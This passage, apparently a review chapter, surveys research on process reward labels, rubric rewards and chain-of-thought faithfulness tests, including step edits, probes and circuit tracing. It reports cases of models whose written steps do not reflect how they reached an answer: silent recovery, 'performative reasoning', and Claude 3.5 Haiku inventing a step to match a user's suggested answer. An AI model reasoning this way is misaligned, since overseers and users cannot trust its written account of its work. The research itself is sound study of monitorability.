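Process supervision needs judgements of individual steps. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, obtained them from people who followed detailed instructions. Human labelling is reliable but slow and expensive, so many developers infer the step labels from final answers instead.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to score a step automatically. A program has a model finish the solution several times from that step. Under the more lenient of two common rules, the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Under the other, the step's score is the share of attempts that reach it.

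Labeling a step correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer can reward wrong steps, as final-answer grading does. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of the eight will do so 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled correct. On hard problems, the method can also label correct steps wrong. If each continuation from a correct step has only a 5% chance of success, all eight will fail 66% of the time. The label also depends on which model finishes the solution, although whether a step is correct depends only on the text and the problem.

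Xie and colleagues' noise-aware method changes the step labels in two stages. First, a language model checks the continuations that reached the right answer for later steps that explicitly correct the step in question. The method counts any continuation with such a correction as a failure for that step. Second, a reward model trains on the new labels and scores every step. If a score differs from the step's label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again.

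On ProcessBench, where Zheng and colleagues had people mark the first wrong step, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first change and 57.4 after both. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and another reward model of the same size, trained on far more data, scored 73.5. The new reward model helped less with choosing answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions on four benchmarks, average accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for a majority vote.

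The first change handles only explicit corrections. If a continuation reaches the right answer without mentioning the earlier mistake, the judge finds no correction, and the continuation still counts in favor of the false step. Miracle steps and errors that cancel out can pass in the same way. The second change might catch some of these, but only if the reward model has already learned to recognize them from partly wrong labels.

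### Rubric rewards

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem instead of inferring step labels from later answers. The rubric had to accept any valid method and require the checks and connections missing from common false positives. In the example they gave Gemini, a student must prove that four points form a square. One point is for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties, and three for connecting these to the conclusion. Proving only that the sides are equal would not earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

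Gemini then used the rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict these scores, and its predictions served as the reward for training a second model of the same size. Mang and colleagues compared this second model with one that had trained on the same problems with an outcome reward. With 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024, the results were:

| Reward | At least one right answer | At least one right answer with verified reasoning |
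|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions leaving more room for small slips. Their example is the problem about repeatedly reflecting and moving a point, which the outcome-trained model got right by miscounting. The rubric-trained model proved that applying the process twice returns the point to where it started, and correctly derived the answer from that. While checking the result, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), but the next point in its list was correct.

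Gemini had a part in every stage. It wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and verified the final solutions. The rubric-trained model might therefore have learned what Gemini accepts rather than how to reason soundly. Human labels on a smaller sample provide a check:

| Reward | Right answers read | Flawed according to people | Flawed solutions that Gemini passed |
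|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 403 | 152 (38%) | 8 |
| Rubric | 457 | 153 (33%) | 1 |

Gemini passed only one of the rubric-trained model's flawed solutions, which suggests that the model had not learned to exploit errors in Gemini's grading. Gemini was too strict, rejecting about one in six of the solutions that people considered sound, at similar rates for both models.

However, the human labels show a much smaller improvement than the headline figures. The false positive rate fell by only about four percentage points, which could be chance. In this sample, rubric training seems mainly to have added sound solutions, which rose from 251 to 304 while the number of false positives hardly changed. The 71% reduction in miracle steps also excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, because Mang and colleagues wanted to examine errors that the rubric reward could have addressed.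 Of the solutions that their own reward model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still false positives.

### Sounder steps without greater faithfulness

A grader sees only the text, so process supervision rewards steps that look sound. Suppose a model recalls that the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55. An outcome reward gives it full credit even if it writes that the numbers form five pairs that each add up to 12, while a rubric reward requires the correct sum of 11. Training with the rubric reward would then make the written solution sound, but the answer would still come from memory, and the false line that might have made a reader suspicious would be gone.

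Uesato and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2022. They noted that written steps let people supervise reasoning in ordinary language, but that most of the computation may still happen inside the network and need not match the text.

Miracle steps may have become less common because the rubric-trained model stopped jumping to answers it recalled, or because it kept recalling them but learned to write better derivations. But recall is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. On about eight of the 30 AIME problems, the rubric-trained model found a right answer where the outcome-trained model had found none in 1,024 attempts. If the model had stored those answers, some would probably have appeared under either reward. On these problems, learning to write sound steps may have let the model reach answers it couldn't reach without writing them out, in which case the steps would be more faithful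 as well as sounder. Mang and colleagues did not edit either model's steps to see whether the answers changed, so their results can't show how often the answers depended on the steps.

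## Changing the written steps and watching the answer

To test whether the answer causally depends on the written steps, a researcher changes some of them, lets the model continue from the edited text, and compares the new answer with the old one. If the answer changes, the edited steps probably affected it. If it stays the same, the model may have reached it by processing the question internally. The implications for faithfulness are less clear.

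### Four edits to one calculation

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic designed four such tests. Their example is a model that calculates 5! in three lines. It writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and that the final answer is therefore 120.

| Test | Edited steps | Answer in the illustration |
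|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the first line, 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | 50 |
| Inserted mistake | The second line gives the product as 100, and the model writes the rest | 100 |
| Paraphrase | "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5", and so on | 120 |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots | 100 |

These made-up answers illustrate a model that depends on the content of its steps. It fails without the multiplication, repeats a false product, and gives the same answer when the steps are reworded.

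Truncating the steps and inserting mistakes both test for post-hoc reasoning, in which a model writes steps when its answer is already settled. If the model could answer 120 after the first line alone, the later lines made no difference. Paraphrasing tests whether the model has hidden useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the steps with filler tokens tests whether the extra computation alone improves the answer. Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and did not treat any of them as proof of faithfulness.

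The researchers ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampling 100 solutions per question. The solutions averaged about four sentences. For the truncation test, they cut each solution after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at each cut. For the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. At least 80% of these errors were plausible.

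The scores below summarize how often the answer changed across all the places where the text was cut or edited. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
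| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing the steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It did so less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions, so most of those answers did not need the steps. The gain in accuracy was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on the steps. On LogiQA, the steps raised the score by only one point, but the answers depended on them more than on any other set except AQuA. The steps must have changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

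Replacing the written steps with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the steps hardly reduced it. In this model, neither the extra tokens nor information hidden in the wording explained the benefit of writing steps.

Multiple-choice answers can hide a model's dependence on its written steps. One AQuA question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the false step.

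Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without steps. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often with larger models and easier sums. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model.

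Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned that measure. A weak model that favours option A will often choose A both with and without steps, and the measure counts this as ignoring the steps. When they corrected for such biases, small models looked much less unfaithful. A straight-line fit on accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). The measure may therefore mainly reflect how easily a model can answer the questions.

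### Open and silent recovery

Lanham and colleagues counted how often answers changed, without sorting the unchanged ones by what the model wrote after the mistake. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, did this sorting by hand for OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama-3 70B. They used four sets of arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K. For each model and set, they took 300 solutions with valid steps and a right answer, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish.

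The researchers checked that the answer depended on each number they changed, so a model that carried the error forward would get the wrong answer. This check excludes mistakes like Minerva's miscounted rows, which would have left the answer unchanged even if the model had relied on them. A right answer after one of these edits therefore means the model recovered from the error.

Three student annotators sorted the recoveries. They counted a recovery as open if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one. They counted it as silent if the correct value appeared later with no explanation, or if the text after the error was incoherent. Yee and colleagues call open recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful, but they define faithful text as text that gives a reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to soundness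 than to a match with the model's computation.

Some answers relied partly on the false line and partly on the correct value. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. In the edited text, Samantha had $123 instead of $125. GPT-4 used the $123 to calculate that Daisy had $173, but then used the correct $125 for Samantha when it added the three amounts, which gave $398. The correct total is $400, and using $123 throughout would have given $396.

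Yee and colleagues tested three factors that might affect recovery:

- **Size of the error.** They raised the number by either 1 or 101.
- **Expectation of an error.** They replaced ten characters in the earlier text to look like typing errors, or told the model to notice and fix any mistakes.
- **Evidence for the right value.** They changed a newly calculated number, a number copied from earlier in the text, or a calculated number in both of the first two places it appeared. A copied number is easy to check, whereas a repeated error makes the false value look established.

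The table pools the four problem sets using the published percentages. Each cell gives the share of all responses before and after the change.

| Change | Model | Open recovery | Silent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 101 instead of 1 | GPT-4 | 56% → 87% | 20% → 10% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 2% | 61% → 87% |
| | Llama-3 70B | 4% → 16% | 44% → 73% |
| Typing errors in earlier text | GPT-4 | 57% → 72% | 20% → 15% |
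| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 1% | 65% → 98% |
| | Llama-3 70B | 4% → 3% | 56% → 65% |
| Instruction to fix mistakes | GPT-4 | 57% → 64% | 20% → 18% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 15% | 65% → 60% |
| | Llama-3 70B | 4% → 8% | 56% → 50% |
| Error in a copied number | GPT-4 | 57% → 66% | 20% → 31% |
| Error repeated in the text | GPT-4 | 57% → 18% | 20% → 23% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. Most of the results fit Yee and colleagues' summary that whatever made one kind of recovery more common made the other less common. But larger errors made both kinds more common in Llama-3, and errors in copied numbers did the same in GPT-4. Only the instruction to fix mistakes increased open recovery and reduced silent recovery in all three models, and for GPT-4 the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

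Yee and colleagues infer from these differences that models have two separate modes of reasoning, and that the text does not fully capture the internal processes behind one of them. A simpler explanation is that the model repairs the error in the same way each time and only sometimes writes the repair down. A recovery can't be both open and silent, so if the model wrote down more of its repairs, the rate of open recovery would rise and the rate of silent recovery would fall. The differences between models also look partly like differences in writing habits, since GPT-4 usually recovered openly and Claude almost never did.

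Repeated errors cut GPT-4's open recovery by more than two thirds but left silent recovery about the same. This is harder to explain if silent recoveries are just open ones without the comment, because both should then have fallen. However, the silent rate for repeated errors varied from 7% on one set of problems to 41% on another, so the pooled figure combines very different results.

Whichever explanation is right, a silent recovery is a false positive whose cause we partly know, because the experimenter wrote the false line. The correct answer doesn't follow from that line, and the text doesn't explain how the model got back to the correct value. Silent recoveries show that models can reach the right answer despite a false line, and that some models do so often. We still can't conclude that Minerva did this in the geometric mean solution, because its mistakes there may have cancelled out.

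### Reasoning models

These models wrote short solutions. Newer reasoning models write at length and often check their own work, which gives them more chances to recover. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine openly available reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

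- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of everything so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

Each model continued eight times from every edited text, producing about 1.5 million continuations in total. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. Most models were almost perfectly robust to most changes. Earlier interruptions reduced robustness more, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust. The strongest models still reached the right answer more than 99% of the time after five successive wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between them.

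A model's written steps often show how it recovered from an inserted error. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) Von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. Its answer didn't change, but saying that the model ignored the false rule would be misleading, because its next sentence responded to it.

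An automatic classifier found expressions of doubt in about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning, and in a larger share just after an edit. The rate returned to normal within about five sentences. These results only partly support von Recum and colleagues' claim that doubt is a central recovery mechanism, because doubt was only slightly more common in attempts that ended in the right answer. On a set of logic problems, forcing models to write "Wait" after the edit raised robustness by 21 percentage points when the edit inserted an unrelated topic early on, but by about one point or less when the edit was a wrong step or a false fact. The models may already have been so good at recovering from wrong steps and false facts that they had little room to improve.

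Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it preserved the meaning in the 100 cases that von Recum and colleagues checked by hand. This seems to conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that wording hardly mattered. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the effect to a change in how much the models checked later. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became 22% to 62% shorter. The result could also mean that reasoning models hide information in their wording, but von Recum and colleagues' explanation is simpler and doesn't require this.

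In another experiment, one model took over from another 30% of the way through, after an edit. The figures show how often the second model was robust:

| Model that began the reasoning | Finished by the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Finished by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The 1.5-billion-parameter model | 65.3% | 97.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 99.3% |

A better finishing model helped by more than 30 percentage points, compared with about two for a better beginning. At that stage, the result depended much more on what the second model could do than on the steps it received. But the second model still had 70% of the reasoning to write, so the experiment can't show that the answer was independent of the written reasoning as a whole.

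### Errors in someone else's working

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the edited beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They tested five kinds of edit, using 100 problems for each. Putting a false result in one equation lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 18 percentage points. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy after a correct beginning | Accuracy after a false equation |
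|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The small models seem to have carried the error forward, while the large ones repaired it. This is a more natural reading than treating dependence on the written steps as faithfulness, which would make Ministral 3B the most faithful of these models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. Bentham and colleagues raised a version of this problem: a score for dependence can mostly reflect how capable the model is.

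The printed solutions show three responses to a false equation. GPT-4o mini received 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received 40 − 7 = 89, recalculated it as 33 and noted that the partial solution had a typo. Mistral Large received the same equation, wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, and then used 33 without mentioning the 89. Yee and colleagues' annotators would have counted this as open recovery because the model redid the calculation, but a reader could not tell from the model's text that anything had been wrong.

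The other edits lowered scores less. Changing the units partway through (giving seconds instead of minutes, for instance) reduced them by about nine points, although Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't specify a unit. Removing steps reduced them by about two points. This small drop is weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning than Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, because the models could write out the missing steps before answering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one of the printed examples.

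A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may change its answer without using the false step that was added. In one problem, a person does 30 squats and plans to do 5 more each day, so the answer for three days later is 45. Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct steps and added the claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B interpreted the question to mean that the daily increase itself grows by 5, and answered 60 without using the false equation.

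Recovery also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Amjith and colleagues gave their model competition problems with solutions that began with a flawed step written by GPT-4o mini. One such step inverted the fraction in the formula for the interior angle of a regular polygon, which would give a seven-sided figure angles of 252°. Before training, the model solved 20% of the problems with flawed openings. Ordinary training with an outcome reward did not raise that figure, although the trained model solved 41% of normal problems. Von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery partly because they kept only problems that every model had already solved.

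### What an unchanged answer means

An unchanged answer could mean that the steps never mattered, or that the model read the false line, compared it with the question and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues' scores don't distinguish these cases, although the model was using the text closely in the second. Reading the continuation helps if the model writes out the correction. Otherwise, both explanations remain possible.

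The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*. Tests like these check whether the question affects the answer only through the written steps. nostalgebraist argued that this condition is not necessary for faithfulness, because a model can do internally the same calculation that it writes down, and not sufficient, because a model can write steps to suit an answer that is already fixed.

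We also wouldn't always want a model to depend entirely on its written steps. If it makes a mistake in a step but has other grounds for the right answer, most users would prefer that it give the right answer, and they might reasonably want it to mention the mistake too.

The objection limits what the experiments show, but they are still useful. A right answer after a false line shows that the model could reach the answer without that line, but not that it did so in the unedited solution. When the written steps and the internal processing agree, either could produce the answer. An edit makes them disagree, so the experiment shows which one determines the answer when they conflict, though most solutions contain no such conflict.

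The edits can also be unlike anything the model would write. An error of 101 in a grade-school sum is conspicuous, and Aravindan and Kejriwal's models were completing text they had not written. Gemini's remark about a typo in "the partial solution" suggests that it did not treat the text as its own. Von Recum and colleagues used each model's own reasoning, but the steps they inserted came from elsewhere. Inserting even a correct step by another model made doubt slightly more common, so some of the doubt after a false step may be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

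Yee and colleagues searched GPT-4's own faulty solutions for natural equivalents of their edits. Of the 74 solutions they considered clear cases, seven contained a calculation error that the model carried forward, and six skipped steps in a way that resembled silent recovery. They take this as preliminary evidence that both behaviours occur naturally, but most of the errors were of other kinds.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning against which to check their tests. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) instead used human judgements of faithfulness to check automatic measures that need no access to a model's internals. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better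 than guessing.

| Solutions | Automatic measures | A language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Wrong answer | Not detectably above chance | 0.68 |

The measures work best when the answer is right, as it is in every false positive, but even then they rank about one pair in three in the wrong order. The human judgements are also an imperfect standard because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, they may reflect only plausibility. The judge may do better partly because it responds to the same features of the text as people do.

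Yee and colleagues put errors into solutions that had reached the right answer, and so did von Recum and colleagues. A closer test of false positives would start from a mistake the model made itself. A researcher could restart Minerva's geometric mean solution after its first false line, an expression worth about 260, and sample many continuations. If most ended at about 260, the original 450 probably came from a lucky second error. If most returned to 450, the model got the answer from something other than the false line, and the researcher would have to look for the source in the question, the earlier lines or the model's internal processing.

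## Evidence from direct answers and from inside the model

When a model gives a right answer after a false step, researchers can look for the answer's real source in two ways. They can ask the model the same question without letting it write any steps, or they can examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, while it writes. Either method can show that the answer was available from somewhere other than the written steps. Showing that the model used that other source is harder, because researchers have to interfere with the source and see whether the answer changes.

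### Sixty-four guesses

Mang and colleagues suspected that a model takes a miracle step when it already has the answer. They made their 4-billion-parameter model output only a final answer, and listed its 64 most likely answers using beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers one token at a time. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of false positive.

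Random guessing can't explain this. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time, and some of the model's guesses, such as 1,350, weren't possible AIME answers. But finding the right answer on the list is weak evidence that the model had it, since the model might well have chosen another candidate if it had only one guess.

Mang and colleagues think that the model probably memorized many of these answers during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. They considered three other explanations and found them insufficient:

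- **The problems are easy.** The model solved fewer than 20% of problems in a single attempt on benchmarks like AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, even when it wrote out steps.
- **The answers are easy to guess.** There are too many possible answers for luck to succeed this often.
- **The model estimates the answer from clues in the question.** Mang and colleagues would then expect much less success on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula, an interval or a function. The success rates were similar.

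The third argument is the weakest. A wide range of possible answers is no obstacle to guessing if the actual answers tend to be simple, and the OlympiadBench answers that Mang and colleagues print include 2 and f(x) = 1/x. They also print 13 of the candidates for each of three AIME problems, and these look like estimates:

| Right answer | Subject of the problem | Some of the candidates | Pattern in the 13 candidates |
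|---|---|---|---|
| 809 | A game played with up to 2,024 tokens | 1012, 675, 1350, 809, 808, 506 | Many are close to simple fractions of 2,024 |
| 468 | A triangle inside a circle of radius 13 | 312, 208, 325, 1040, 338, 182 | Twelve are multiples of 13 |
| 540 | The largest value of an expression with complex numbers | 600, 768, 1200, 900, 1080, 960 | All are multiples of 6 |

There are 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000. A model that guessed 64 of them at random would include 468 about 84% of the time, without remembering anything about the problem. In the game problem, the right answer is two fifths of 2,024, rounded down, and the list also contains 807, 808 and 810. A stored memory of 809 would do little to explain why the model favoured these neighbours. Mang and colleagues take the lists as a sign that the model used knowledge relevant to each problem. That seems right, but the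 knowledge need not be a memory of the answer.

The difference between 83% and 63% is better evidence for a link with miracle steps, but it may be partly chance. If it comes from the 21 miracle steps and 110 other errors in their breakdown of error types, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Problems with simple answers could also produce it, because a simple answer is easier both to guess and to jump to. It would help to know whether the right answer was also on the list about 83% of the time for problems the model solved soundly. If so, having the answer in advance would not be specific to miracle steps.

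The model may also do part of the work internally. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which a model answered questions that combine two facts. Its early layers identified the link between the facts, and later layers used it. The number of layers limits how many such steps a model can chain internally. Models can also take shortcuts. In one study of arithmetic without written steps, models often treated the order of operations as irrelevant, and their accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements. So when a model reaches a right answer without relying on its written steps, its internal work may be no sounder than those steps.

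Problems from a competition held after the model's training would separate these explanations better, because the model could estimate or calculate their answers but could not have memorized them. If the right answer were on the list just as often for these new problems, memorization would not be needed to explain it. Even if the right answer were often on the list, the probe would show only that an answer was available without steps, not that the model used it when writing a particular solution.

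### Reading the answer while the model writes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a model's final answer, from the model's hidden states. If a probe can predict the answer early in the solution, the hidden states already contain information about it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not.

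They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished solution:

1. A probe predicted it from the hidden states up to that point. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used a kind that learns which tokens to give most weight.
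2. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the steps and judged whether they had yet indicated an answer. It could reply that they had not.

In each case, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's eventual answer, even if that answer was wrong. The questions had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

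On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues scored the probe and the forced answers by the difference between how fast their accuracy rose during the reasoning and how fast the reader's did. A score near 0 means that the two rose together, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

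| Model | Questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues say this is because most MMLU questions need only recall, while GPQA questions need several steps of reasoning. Model size also matters. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the largest model's answer almost immediately, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, so a question that one model answers from memory may require another to reason.

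"Performative" may be too harsh a word for some of this reasoning. A person who remembers a formula may still derive it again to be sure, and the derivation is a real check even if it changes nothing. It would mislead only if the person presented it as how they found the formula. Still, the checking seldom mattered on the easier questions. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, it used up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

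Some phrases did reflect changes in the hidden states. Backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though not consistently at the same point as the shift. A "wait" therefore suggests that the model was uncertain at some stage of the response, but does not reliably show when it changed its answer.

These results add to the evidence from direct answers by showing when during the reasoning a probe can read the model's answer. The forced answers confirm that the model could already give that answer at that point. The results don't show whether the later steps contributed to the model's final answer. Boppana and colleagues also didn't test open-ended mathematics, where a probe would have to identify a number or an expression instead of one of four letters.

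### Information that stays after its use

A probe can also succeed when the model is no longer using the information. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found this with logic problems, mainly in Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model. Each problem was a nested expression like "(True and False) or (True xor True)", but with 31 operations, and the model worked through them in a fixed order. The model gave the right final answer 99% of the time with its steps and 59% without them, so it needed the steps to do much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

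Chun and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on training a classifier. They took the hidden states at the same point in 256 solutions, divided them by whether a given operation came out true or false, and calculated

capacity = 2 / N*

where N* is the number of random dimensions that a flat boundary needs to separate the two groups. A high capacity means that the true and false cases lie far enough apart for a few dimensions to suffice.

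The capacity for each operation peaked just before the model wrote that operation's result, then fell quickly. It peaked again, less strongly, when a later operation needed the result. Ordinary probes, however, could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues distinguish information that the model merely retains from information that is ready for use, and a probe alone can't separate the two.

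The second peak still appeared when the researchers had the model write a row of asterisks in place of the working, so it was not just preparation for writing the earlier result again. They found the same pattern in two other models, and in a task where the model had to apply rules about age, income and savings to a description of an applicant.

Chun and colleagues see this as evidence that the model reasons as it writes rather than justifying an answer it has already settled on. The timing fits that view, at least for tasks that the model can't do without steps. But they did not alter the separated states to see whether the answers changed, so the measure gives a better idea of when the model might use a result but doesn't prove that the model uses it. They also leave open whether competition mathematics, which has no fixed order of steps, would show the same pattern.

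### Tracing the computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further by interfering with the hidden states themselves. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a method called circuit tracing:

1. They trained a replacement for part of the model, in which 30 million "features" stand in for the original neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, but a feature often corresponds to one recognizable concept.
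2. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features had influenced one another and the output.
3. They removed the minor influences and grouped features with related meanings.
4. They suppressed or replaced some of these features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In their introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both paths at once.

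The same study traced how the model added 36 and 59. Working in parallel, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another found its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation is sound but unfaithful, because it doesn't match the computation. However, the model gave it after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought, and the case doesn't show that steps written beforehand are equally unreliable. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used it.

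In another case, the model wrote its steps before the answer. It had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out internally, and multiply the result by 5. The user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing 0.8 because 5 times 0.8 is 4. A reader of the solution would see an ordinary forward calculation.

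A reader who commented on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compared this with how the model writes rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues had found that it often picks the last word of a line in advance and then writes the line to end there, so in both cases the model starts from the end. The cosine example is also a likely case of causal dependence without faithfulness. The final answer may well have depended on the 0.8, since 4 follows from it, but the text omits where the 0.8 came from. If the user's number had been right, final-answer grading would have passed the solution.

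Of the methods discussed here, circuit tracing gives the strongest evidence that a model used particular information, but only for particular prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, and even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the original does. The backwards calculation shows that a model can invent a step to suit an answer, but not how many of Minerva's false lines arose this way.

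### Comparing hidden states with the written steps

Tracing each solution by hand would be too slow for a large audit, so some researchers are trying to detect unfaithful steps automatically. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that translates hidden states into words. For each layer, it estimates how changing the hidden state would affect what the model later writes, and from this it estimates which words the state makes more likely.

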